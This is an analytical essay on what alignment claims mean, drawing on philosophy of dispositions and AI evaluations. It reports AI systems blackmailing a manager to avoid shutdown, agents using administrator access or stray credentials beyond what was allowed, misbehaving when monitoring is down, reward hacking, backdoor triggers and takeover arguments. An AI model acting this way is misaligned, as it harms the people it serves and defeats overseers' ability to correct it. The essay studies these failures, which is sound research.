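New information, new permissions and extra time to think do not change a model's weights. Even a long train of thought reaches a language model as a series of inputs, because the model receives its own earlier reasoning as input while it writes. A claim about every possible input therefore already covers these gains, provided it allows for longer inputs and more chances to go wrong. Developers can also test how a model behaves with these gains, for example by writing a list of passwords into a file or setting up a simulated server where the agent has full permissions.

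Further training produces a different system. The upgraded agent, which notices working credentials 80% of the time, has the same name and developer as the old one but may respond differently to any given input. A test of the old weights is evidence about the new ones only to the extent that training preserves what the test measured. A small update probably preserves most of it, but if each of 50 successive updates has a 99% chance of preserving good conduct, the chance that all of them do is only about 61%.

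A promise that a model's successors will be aligned is therefore a promise that the training procedure will produce only aligned models. Kalai's proposal to evaluate alignment processes instead of single models follows the same logic. Such a promise is hard to verify because each new model is only one trial of the procedure. After ten upgrades without a problem, a developer could be 95% confident only that the chance of failure per upgrade is below about 26%, and even that assumes the next upgrade resembles the last ten.

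This also complicates the omnipotence test. The test is easy to apply to a program that stores its goal separately from its knowledge, because one can imagine replacing the knowledge and keeping the goal, but nobody knows how to separate the two in a trained network. Teaching a language model every fact would take a lot of training, and different ways of teaching it might leave it with different motives. There may then be no single answer to what this particular model would do if it knew everything, though designers can still use the test to look for plans that rely on ignorance.

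Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a gain in capability can invalidate an alignment claim even if the system's values don't change. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. If it later becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, "transparent" could mean explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the training never had to distinguish the two. He concludes that a fixed description of values will fit less and less well as systems become more capable and independent, although he accepts that it may be good enough for a narrow tool under outside supervision. He proposes that values keep developing in response to what happens, but that is safe only if the system accepts the corrections.

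### Drives that are harmless until the options widen

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, have made the best-known argument for judging systems by what they would do with far greater abilities. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

They argue that training gives a system a tangle of drives that happen to lead to good results in training, rather than the intended goal. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares compares this to human appetite. A taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well, because the sweet and fatty foods available were mostly good for them. Then people invented fast food. What people wanted had always differed from what was good for them, but the difference only mattered once technology gave them more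 to choose from.

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if today's models are strange only in extreme cases, a superintelligent system would face extreme cases all the time, because it would have options that no person or machine had ever had. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system's goal depends on only some of the things it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

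Suppose an agent manages a company's servers, and its only goal is to keep them fast. Each daily backup slows the servers by 1%. Its permissions let it run nine to eleven backups a day, so it runs nine, and nobody minds. After an upgrade, it can choose any number. It chooses zero, and the first disk failure destroys the company's records. The upgrade did not strengthen the agent's preference for speed, but it let the agent act on that preference fully.

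The second part of their argument concerns testing. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the supplement, explains that people have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold once it is. Nobody can test it thoroughly at that point, because a failure would leave no chance to try again. Carlsmith distinguishes between safe and dangerous inputs because of the same worry.

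*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between ordinary and superintelligent AI. If ability rises gradually, developers will meet many intermediate systems, study how each one fails and perhaps use them to help with later ones. Gradual progress would shorten the extrapolation but not remove it, since some system will still be the first that could do irreversible harm if it chose to.

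### Rejecting an action and pursuing an outcome

Carlsmith accepts much of this argument, including the danger of small errors in a system that optimises extremely hard for a long-term outcome. He adds that even a system with exactly the right long-term values would probably take over, because it could do more good in charge, though it would use the power well. He wants to avoid both kinds of takeover, so he doesn't see better long-term values as the solution.

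He wants a system that rejects certain actions, which he thinks is a more forgiving target. Sorting pictures of cats from other pictures is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible. A sorter with a slightly odd idea of a cat will still get nearly every photograph right, but a search for the most cat-like image will go wherever that idea departs furthest from the normal one. A ban on going rogue works like the sorter, because the system only has to recognise rogue actions, not find the least rogue one.

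Carlsmith illustrates this with a system that cares about something he calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. That system is less predictable than one that cares about honesty itself. But two honest people can also disagree about strange cases, such as whether a misleading silence is a lie, and we don't expect either to commit fraud because of it. For schmonesty to be catastrophic, it would have to differ from honesty in the cases where lying helps the system take power.

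Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system with many drives will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy and that could always use more resources. Carlsmith replies that such a drive gives the system some reason to seek power, but that its other motives and the risk of failure may outweigh that reason. He says Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that the system would give up or risk almost nothing by taking over. That may be true of a vastly superior system, but it is less plausible for one only somewhat more capable than today's.

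To address the problem of testing, he recommends that developers finish raising a system's capability, and test the result, before they give it dangerous options. Moving from training to use would then change the system's surroundings, but developers would already have examined its abilities. This helps most with gains that come from further training, because developers decide when those happen. It helps less with a system that learns while in use or acquires new tools on its own, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident.

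### The nearest unblocked route

A system banned from certain actions may find a harmful route that the ban doesn't cover. This "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem gets worse as the system becomes more capable.

Suppose, for illustration, that for one in every 10,000 actions, a system treats as acceptable something its developers meant to forbid. If it considers ten independent options for a task, the chance that at least one is such an action is about 0.1%. If a more capable version considers 100,000 options, the chance is above 99.99%. Whether it then takes that action depends on how attractive the action is, and harmful actions that a ban missed are often attractive for the same reason that someone wanted to ban them.

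So an error in a ban can have little effect on a system with few options and weak long-term aims, but a large effect on one that searches widely for the best way to reach a distant goal. Carlsmith concedes that companies will want the second kind of system. Someone who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law has given it a goal and a limit that are in tension.

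Carlsmith names further difficulties. The system must give the ban the right weight. If it gives too little, it will break the ban when enough is at stake, and if it gives too much, it will be so anxious to avoid a violation that it is useless. He thinks absolute bans are a bad idea for this reason. A gain in knowledge can also change what the ban covers. A system that learned what "lying" means under one view of the world may come to think in very different terms, and its old concept may no longer apply to the same acts. Perhaps willing obedience is also unnatural for an advanced mind, in which case developers were always working against a strong tendency away from it.

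These problems depend on how capable a system is, and would arise even if its ideals were thoroughly human. Carlsmith's defence is strongest for systems that are moderately better than today's and have a limited number of ways to cause a disaster, and he doesn't claim much more for it. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain smarter-than-human systems, and hopes that intermediate systems will help people find a better method first.

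### What current models can tell us

Researchers disagree about whether any evidence from current models bears on this. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that almost none does, because the systems to worry about are those that can out-plot people, and the only known examples are humans and some groups of humans. Carlsmith thinks that many people who worry about alignment use the evidence selectively. They treat a model's bad behavior in an unfamiliar situation as a warning but give good behavior in one no weight, though if the bad behavior counts as evidence, the good behavior should too.

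The most direct attempt to measure how failures change with capability builds on an idea from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who pointed out that fear of a machine that turns the world into paperclips assumes a "supercoherent" machine, one that consistently pursues a single goal. An AI system could instead fail the way people often do, by working against itself and changing its mind.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

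error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, more of the error came from scatter. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning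 budget usually made its errors more consistent, but this effect was smaller. Averaging several answers reduced the scatter, but an agent can't do this with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks learned the right destination more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

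That conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. In a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that for Google's Gemma 3 models, the scattered share fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions. He also objects that because the measure is a ratio, a model with hardly any error could score very high, and so could a superintelligent system that completely dominated humanity. Someone replying for the research team agreed that the word "incoherence" had misled readers and that parts of the write-up, especially the blog post, overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. The paper now uses the narrower term.

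The coding agent shows that error-incoherence does not measure motive. Count proper conduct as 0 and misconduct as 1, and let p be the agent's rate of misconduct over repeated runs of one task. The average is p, so the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p. Error-incoherence, the share of error from variance, is therefore 1 − p. Suppose the agent takes the credentials whenever it notices that they work. If it happens to notice in 5% of runs before the upgrade, its error-incoherence on those tasks is 95%. If it notices in 80% of runs after the upgrade, the figure is 20%. By this measure its misconduct has changed from mostly incoherent to mostly consistent, although it responds to noticing the credentials in the same way.

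Most of the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* were also tests of ability, and a wrong answer to a chemistry question isn't misconduct. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks had well-specified goals, and they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. Some of the training before the Hugging Face incident did reward the wrong thing, because it rewarded an agent for copying. Commenters on RobertM's post add that developers are deliberately training models to complete longer and longer tasks, which requires the consistency that the study found lacking.

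Comparisons between generations are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks in simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. A better study would measure how often a model recognises an opportunity and, separately, how often it then takes it, and would cover many models instead of two. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 language models and fitted a curve to the ratio between errors in two settings as computing power increased. A developer could use the same method to check whether misconduct falls as fast as ordinary mistakes. If ordinary mistakes halve with every tenfold increase in computing power and misconduct stays level, the ratio of misconduct to mistakes doubles each time.

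Even a smooth curve of that kind would support forecasts only for models not much larger than those measured, and only for gains of the same sort. The evidence so far suggests that longer reflection tends to make the errors of 2025 models less consistent from one attempt to the next. We can't tell from this evidence whether a far more capable successor would fail at random or on purpose.

### People with unlimited power

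Almost no one has a good enough character to pass the omnipotence test. Carlsmith's friend Bob won't kill him given the chance, but few people would be as confident about Bob if he knew every fact and could rearrange the world by wishing. We still call Bob trustworthy, so the test seems to require more than the word "aligned" normally means.

Carlsmith notes that the usual arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster under extreme optimisation would also apply to small differences between two people, or between one person's values at 20 and at 60. That may be a reason to doubt the arguments, or to fear giving any person unlimited power. He adds that AI systems probably differ from people much more than people differ from each other, so trust in a person doesn't carry over to them.

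A defender of the test can reply that Bob could pass without the wisdom to run the universe, by refusing to use his new powers until he had talked to other people. An AI system could likewise pass by stopping and asking. That habit is much narrower than having perfect values, and even a system with rather odd values might have it.

The reply is good, but asking permission is less simple than it sounds. Gains can be gradual. If a system's abilities grow by 1% a week, no single week stands out, but after a year they are 68% greater. The answer also has to come from someone entitled to give it. In the UK institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra asked but sometimes accepted a reply that it had judged to be automated. And a system that knew everything would know how to word its question to get a yes, so it would have to want an honest answer more than it wanted permission.

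Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the habit would survive a large gain in capability, but developers can test smaller gains directly. OpenAI's agents faced an unplanned test of this kind when they gained administrator access, and they kept using it. A tester can leave the same access within an agent's reach and count how often the agent stops and reports it.

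## Whether one bad case refutes the claim

Suppose a tester leaves administrator access within an agent's reach 1,000 times, and the agent reports it 999 times and uses it once. If "aligned" means "behaves well in every case", the one use refutes the claim that the agent is aligned. If it means "behaves well in enough cases", the answer depends on how many are enough. Limiting the claim to a domain doesn't settle which meaning applies, because either can be used in any domain. Philosophers have argued over the same choice for decades, mostly in discussing when a glass counts as fragile.

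### A block with one weak corner

On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. More generally, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain event. The philosopher David Lewis called this analysis "Simple indeed – but false" in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives two standard counterexamples to the simple analysis, which says that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it still seems fragile. A foam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if someone struck it near a man who hates the sound of foam and tears up any dish that makes it. Some defenders of the analysis reply that the wrapped glass has lost the disposition to break when struck, and is only disposed to break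 when struck without its packing. The credential filter raises the same dispute about the coding agent, and a claim that states what is held fixed avoids it.

Even when the set-up is fixed, a single case doesn't settle whether a thing is fragile. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) describes a sturdy concrete block with an "Achilles' heel". It withstands heavy blows but shatters if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force. Nobody would call the block fragile, although a very precise description of a drop might happen to describe the one that shatters it. Similarly, a crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one peculiar drop.

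Another problem is called accidental closeness. Philosophers usually judge what would happen if someone dropped a block by imagining a drop that changes as little as possible about the actual world. The result can then depend on where the block happens to be. If a block with one weak corner hangs above a spike that would catch that corner, it would break if someone dropped it now, but it is no more fragile than an identical block on the floor.

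The simple analysis also can't explain comparisons. A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, but "it would break if someone struck it" is either true or false. Manley and Wasserman therefore propose that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a kind of event if it would respond that way in a suitable proportion of the cases of that event. The champagne glass is more fragile because it would break in more of the cases where someone struck it.

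A suitable proportion can be well below half. In one of their examples, Fred would become violent on about a third of evenings, which is enough to make him disposed to violence in the evening. Similarly, an agent can usually leave credentials alone and still be disposed to misuse them. An alignment claim has to rule out that disposition, so evidence that the agent usually leaves credentials alone isn't enough.

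### What counts as a case

Vetter (2012), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts that fragility depends on the proportion of cases in which a thing would break, but finds a flaw in how Manley and Wasserman count those cases. Suppose a plate has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. On their account, a kind of drop counts towards fragility only if the plate would break in it, which on the usual reading of "would" means breaking every time. No kind of drop meets this condition, so the plate wouldn't be fragile even though it nearly always breaks.

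She concludes that each case must be a complete possible course of events, including what finally happens to the plate. The plate then ends up either broken or whole in every case, and it is fragile because it breaks in 99% of them.

Language models are like this plate, since they choose words partly at random. On Vetter's account, a situation in which the agent has a 5% chance of misbehaving is a large group of fully specified situations, 5% of which end in misconduct. This agrees with the weighted rate of misconduct.

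Manley and Wasserman suggest a different repair, which counts the cases in which the thing would *probably* respond. Vetter objects that this needs two thresholds, one for how probable the response must be and one for how many cases there must be, when hers needs only one. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer her account of the word "fragile", but the two-threshold version can separate agents that hers treats alike. Consider two agents that each meet 1,000 tasks with stray credentials:

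- **Agent A** has a 5% chance of misusing the credentials in every task.
- **Agent B** always misuses them in 50 of the tasks and never in the other 950.

Agents A and B each cause about 50 incidents, but A is unlikely to misbehave on any single attempt at a task, while B is certain to misbehave on 50 particular tasks. Anyone who can repeat a task 14 times has a better than even chance of getting A to misbehave. Getting B to misbehave requires knowing which tasks to use, but then it works every time. B's developer can also look for what those 50 tasks have in common, whereas A's incidents have no such pattern.

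Vetter also objects to the word "suitable". A typical fragile glass might break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it, but in fewer than 1% of all the situations it could be in, including years in a cupboard. Since the suitable proportion can be almost anything, she asks what it has to be suitable for. The coding agent similarly misbehaves in 5% of tasks with stray credentials but in only about five in a million tasks overall. A tolerance chosen for one of these domains is therefore no guide to the right tolerance for the other.

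### A proportion needs a weighting

Even with the domain settled, a proportion of infinitely many cases is not well defined until someone says how to weight them. When the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, about half of any long stretch is even. If we list them instead as 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on, with two even numbers before each odd one, every number still appears exactly once, but about two thirds of any long stretch is even.

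Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, shows that a single kind of event can have infinitely many cases, since someone can strike a glass with any amount of force. Even for a simple physical fact, the share of cases in which it holds then depends on how we weight them. Suppose a glass survives falls of up to one metre and breaks in any longer fall, and we consider all falls of up to two metres. If we weight the heights evenly, the glass breaks in half the cases. If we weight the speeds at impact evenly, it breaks in only 29%, because a fall from one metre already reaches 71% of the speed of a fall from two.

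Even if a maximum length makes a model's possible inputs finite, counting them evenly is no help, because nearly all of them are gibberish.

The table shows the coding agent's behaviour weighted in four ways. The second weights each task by how much misconduct in it would cost, using the earlier invented figures of $100 for an ordinary incident and $10,000 for a misused credential. The third counts ordinary tasks, tasks with stray credentials and tasks with the nonsense string as three equal kinds. The fourth divides the ordinary tasks into 98 kinds, for example by programming language and type of job, making 100 in all.

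| Weighting | Rate of misconduct | Within a tolerance of 1 in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | About 5 in a million | Yes |
| By frequency and harm | About 500 in a million | No |
| Evenly over three kinds | About 32% | No |
| Evenly over 100 kinds | About 1% | No |

The agent behaves identically in all four rows. Only the first weighting puts it within the tolerance. The last two differ by a factor of more than 30 only because someone sorted the ordinary tasks into finer categories.

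Some comparisons don't depend on the weighting. If one agent misbehaves in every case where another does, and in some further cases, its rate of misbehavior is at least as high on any weighting. So training the coding agent to leave credentials alone, without changing anything else, never raises that rate. But if training removes one weakness and introduces another, whether the agent has improved depends on how much weight each one gets.

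### Goods that require good conduct in unlikely cases

If cases are weighted by frequency, a sufficiently unlikely one can have almost no effect on the verdict. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that this is a mistake for goods such as love, honesty and respect. A friend who tells you the truth today benefits you, but he is honest only if he would also have told you the truth in different circumstances, including very improbable ones. Someone who would stop caring for her lover if his name turned out to be Jack, as in Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, doesn't really love him, however unlikely the discovery.

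In *Restating the claims* (2018), Pettit explains why low probability doesn't excuse such failures. People get vaccinated to make a natural danger less likely, but when a danger depends on someone else's choice, they want security against that choice, which is why they are glad of the law's protection even when everyone around them is well-meaning. Someone who treats you well only as long as it suits him may do so for years, but you still depend on his not changing his mind.

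The demand for good conduct allows exceptions. A weightier reason can override it, as when telling the truth would get someone killed, and a person who can no longer act on his reasons has an excuse, as a drugged bank clerk does. If the nonsense string scrambles the agent's processing as a drug would, Pettit's account could excuse the agent. The agent has no such excuse in the case of the stray credentials, because it notices what they are and then uses them.

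*Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) argues that Pettit's theory implies very implausible judgements about value, and *On Love's Robustness* (2018) argues against it that reliable care across possible situations is neither necessary nor sufficient for love. Neither objection affects the narrower point that matters for AI, that probability is a poor guide when someone is choosing the cases.

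That point clearly applies to attackers. To decide whether it also applies to the agent itself, we can ask whether the agent misbehaves whenever it recognises an opportunity, without settling whether an AI system has a will. The coding agent does, however few opportunities it recognises. Pettit makes a similar remark about a gold-digger, who stays disposed to sponge off someone even after that person has lost his money.

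### Traits tied to situations

If unlikely situations count, people turn out to be much less reliable than we usually assume. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argues that most people don't have traits such as compassion or honesty in the sense of behaving that way across widely varying situations. He relies on experiments in which small changes had large effects:

- Students at a theological seminary passed a man who seemed to be in distress. Of those with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry.
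- People heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Alone, 70% of them helped, but only 7% did so when a stranger beside them didn't react.

Doris does accept narrower traits, which he calls local. Someone might be honest at work but not at home, or brave when sailing in rough weather with friends but not elsewhere. On this view, calling someone "compassionate" is incomplete unless we say in which situations, just as calling an AI "aligned" is incomplete unless we name a domain.

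One difficulty is how to divide up the situations. A reviewer of *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Doris never gives a satisfactory account of what a situation is. Honesty "at work" might really be honesty about money, or honesty where lying wouldn't help one's career. Whether people look helpful can also depend on whether we count by incident or by person. *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) describes a study of 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in cities. At least one bystander stepped in during 91% of the incidents, but only about 23% of all bystanders did, or fewer than four of the roughly 16 present at each incident.

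Webber (2007) replies to Doris in *Character, global and local* that a person can have a stable inclination to help and still not act on it when another inclination is stronger. Each experiment gave people a reason to help and also a pressure not to, such as being late or looking foolish. The experiments therefore count against broad traits only if we define a trait as a fixed response to a situation and leave out the inclinations behind it.

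Webber adds that there is no limit to the number of local traits. A full description of one would have to mention hurry, authority, bystanders, whether the victim is a friend, and much else. An AI developer who described an agent this way would have the same problem. Twenty yes-or-no features define just over a million kinds of situation, so testing 1,000 tasks of each kind would take more than a billion tasks. If the agent instead has a few broad inclinations that compete, a developer can vary the pressure on each and use the results to predict its behavior in untested combinations.

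Webber thinks both accounts fit the psychological data equally well, and prefers his own because it is more useful to people trying to improve their character. With a language model, researchers can also alter its internal states and observe the effects. *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which altering the model's internal representations of emotion concepts changed its rates of blackmail, flattery and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to measure). If the same kind of internal state affects several sorts of misconduct, a list of separate responses to separate situations leaves out a shared cause. But the experiment doesn't show that the model has a stable character, and good conduct that depends on such states could change if the states change.

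### An isolated flaw or conditional good conduct

A concrete block's weak corner is an isolated flaw if the block survives landing a few centimetres to one side, and the corner is not evidence about the rest of the block. An agent's failure is similarly isolated if it disappears when a tester changes the input slightly, gives the agent nothing it could use, and has no counterpart elsewhere.

Other rare failures show that the good conduct always depended on some condition. Suppose an agent leaves customer records alone in 99.9% of tasks and copies them in the rest, which are exactly the tasks in which the company's monitoring is down. The 99.9% then measures how reliable the monitoring is. Because the monitoring could fail in every task at once, the copying is more than one weak spot in an otherwise well-behaved agent.

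It is easy to think we have found such a condition when there is none. If we describe a situation as completely as Vetter recommends, every failure is certain in that exact situation, so we can always say that the agent fails "whenever things are just like this". A proposed condition explains something only if it predicts failures that its proposer hasn't yet seen. In the monitoring case, testers could switch the monitoring off for a random half of new tasks and check whether the copying happens in that half.

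A rare or strange flaw is not necessarily isolated. The earlier agent that misuses credentials only in files signed by one bank fails on a tiny fraction of inputs, and the signature has no obvious connection with credentials. But if someone trained the agent to behave that way, the flaw is a back door, and anyone who can get the bank to sign a file can trigger it.

The easier a weak spot is to find, the more often people will use it. The coding agent causes about 51 incidents a month, and the more generous tolerance allows 100. The nonsense string works nine times in ten, so attackers could push the agent over that limit by sending the string 55 times a month. That may never happen if finding the string takes a research team a year, but it probably will if finding it takes an afternoon or someone posts it online.

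What we can learn from one failure also depends on how easy it was to find. If the coding agent's true rate is at most one incident in 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 tasks from its use has at most about a 1% chance of including one. A single incident in such a sample is strong evidence against the claim. A failure found after a program has tried ten million specially written inputs is little evidence about the rate in use, but it shows what a search of that size can find.

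If an agent used its administrator access once in 1,000 trials, that result is strong evidence against a claim that it does so at most once in 100,000 such opportunities. The same result supports a claim that it does so at most once in 100. The single case by itself refutes only a claim that the agent never does so.

### Where enough cases can be enough

An "enough cases" reading works best for the situations expected in deployment, because tasks can be weighted by how often they occur in use. Nobody can then change the rate of bad cases by choosing a convenient way to sort the tasks. But Pettit's objection still applies, because a low rate in use doesn't show that the agent would hold back if opportunities to misbehave became common.

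For reachable situations, the reading works within each kind of situation but not across kinds. This brings back the difficulty with Doris's situations, because a developer who defines the kinds too broadly can hide a failure inside one of them. If the kinds are too narrow, no test has enough cases of any one kind. It seems best to define the kinds before seeing the results, based on the opportunity they give the agent, such as finding a password or losing its monitor.

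If an alignment claim covers every possible input, it can't be read as a claim about a proportion of inputs, because an attacker will ignore whatever weighting the claim uses. A claim limited to what a search of a stated kind and budget can find doesn't involve a proportion, so one bad case found within that budget refutes it.

Treating an alignment claim as a claim about how often a model behaves well also doesn't suit large gains in capability. Nobody has a record of far more capable successors from which to estimate that frequency, and any weighting of the possible successors would be a guess. If the first failure could leave people unable to correct the system, how it would have behaved in later cases doesn't matter. For smaller gains, developers can count cases as they would for any other model.

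## What a contrived scenario shows about real ones

Misconduct is harder to interpret when researchers built the scenario to produce it. In 2025, Anthropic tested leading AI models in a fictional corporate scenario, and many of them resorted to blackmail. No customer will ever run that scenario, so the experiment may not count against an alignment claim that covers only the situations a model will meet in use.

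### The blackmail experiments

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown, although nobody had asked it to do anything malicious. In a text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) reports rates of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, the models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

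In the formula for the weighted rate of misconduct, 96% is p(s) for a single situation s. The experiment doesn't measure w(s), the weight of that situation in real use, so these figures don't estimate how often models blackmail people. If one task in a billion were like this one, such tasks would add about one incident per billion tasks.

The researchers also kept changing the scenario, closing off harmless options until the harmful one looked best. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explains in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if a model tried emailing the chief executive, for example, the team added a line saying that he was on a plane. Lynch doesn't accept that this amounted to telling the model to commit blackmail, because the model could always decide that blackmail was wrong and let the company replace it. He wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as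 possible, to teach people what the risks look like.

### The chimpanzee comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies like this one repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language. In the 1970s, several teams believed their apes had learned to sign. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he recorded and analysed every session, he found the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they wanted to see.

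Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute think that an elaborate scenario can prompt a model in much the same way. The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The researchers accept that it shows models can blackmail, but say it reveals little about how inclined models are to do so or how often they would in the real world, because nobody knows whether a less contrived scenario would have had the same result.

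Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that some findings are alarming only because of the story. Several experiments give a model two conflicting aims, such as finishing a task and shutting itself down, and count any wavering as resistance to shutdown. They suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and also that another is better. It might waver just as much, and nobody would worry. This is a good test for the shutdown experiments, but it fits the blackmail study less well. Developers train models not to threaten people, so a model that commits blackmail has acted despite a strong reason not to, unlike a model that picks the wrong dessert.

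Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that its authors had always presented it as stress-testing that, in words quoted by Transformer, "doesn't represent normal usage". He agrees that anyone who claims to have measured a model's inclinations needs control conditions, because researchers can get almost any behaviour by asking for it. He sees the blackmail study instead as an attempt to break a claim such as "this model always follows its developer's rules". One failure refutes that claim, because it allows no exceptions across a very wide range of situations. The experiment did not test a claim about ordinary use, and neither side says it did.

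Researchers disagree about how much a model's conduct in a story reveals about the model. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor, whose ruthlessness on stage doesn't predict how he will treat his friends. Hubinger replies that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant, so that character's dispositions matter whatever lies behind it. The actor comparison also fails because an actor knows when he is on stage. In the security tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models attacked real companies while their instructions described a simulation.

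### Three readings of the same failure

There are at least three ways to read a failure in a contrived scenario:

- **A counterexample.** The model misbehaved on this input, so any claim whose domain includes the input, with a tolerance below the observed rate, is false.
- **Evidence of a mechanism.** Something in the model produced the misconduct, such as a tendency to put an assigned goal above other people's interests, and it could act in ordinary situations too.
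- **An artefact of the prompt.** This particular wording happened to bring out the behaviour. A slightly different wording wouldn't, and nothing follows about other situations.

The blackmail result is a counterexample to any alignment claim that covers every possible input. Whether it also counts against a claim about reachable situations depends on whether something like the scenario could arise. Most of its elements are ordinary. Companies give models access to email, people write about replacing software, and some employees have secrets. But these rarely occur together in a situation where the model has no harmless way to avoid being replaced.

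If the blackmail is evidence of a mechanism, it is relevant to every kind of claim, including one about ordinary use. Contrived scenarios present an obvious opportunity for misconduct, so they mostly measure the model's willingness to take it. That is useful for a claim about capability gains, since a more capable successor will recognise more opportunities without help.

To tell a mechanism from an artefact, researchers can change the scenario and see whether the misconduct changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. But comparing the original scenario with only one altered version can mislead them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, with or without a threat and however the scenario is worded. A researcher tries 20 wordings of a scenario that threatens the model, running each 20 times. There is nearly an 80% chance that at least one wording will show misconduct in three or more runs.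 If the researcher keeps that wording, removes the threat and runs it another 20 times, he should expect one case of misconduct, and the threat will appear to have caused most of the original cases.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, also from the UK AI Security Institute, set out to avoid this error, which they call circular analysis. They built 11 test environments. In one, a model decides which messages a chief executive should see and can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the model. The first versions typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers too had to adjust them to get some. But they tested each change on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models, not only on the combination most likely to produce misconduct.

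They then varied 12 features independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Six features were "strategic", meaning that they affected whether misconduct would serve the model's aims. These included whether the prompt gave it a goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether it faced replacement. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. They fitted the results to the formula

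odds of misconduct = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting odds for a given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Adding to an exponent multiplies the result, so each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

This approach is to study what raises or lowers the rate of misconduct, without estimating the rate in real use. Relative effects may carry over from the laboratory better than rates do. If a conflict of goals doubles the odds of misconduct both in the laboratory and in use, a developer who knows the ordinary rate can predict how it will change when conflicts become more common. Nobody has yet shown that the effects carry over, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results apply to more natural settings.

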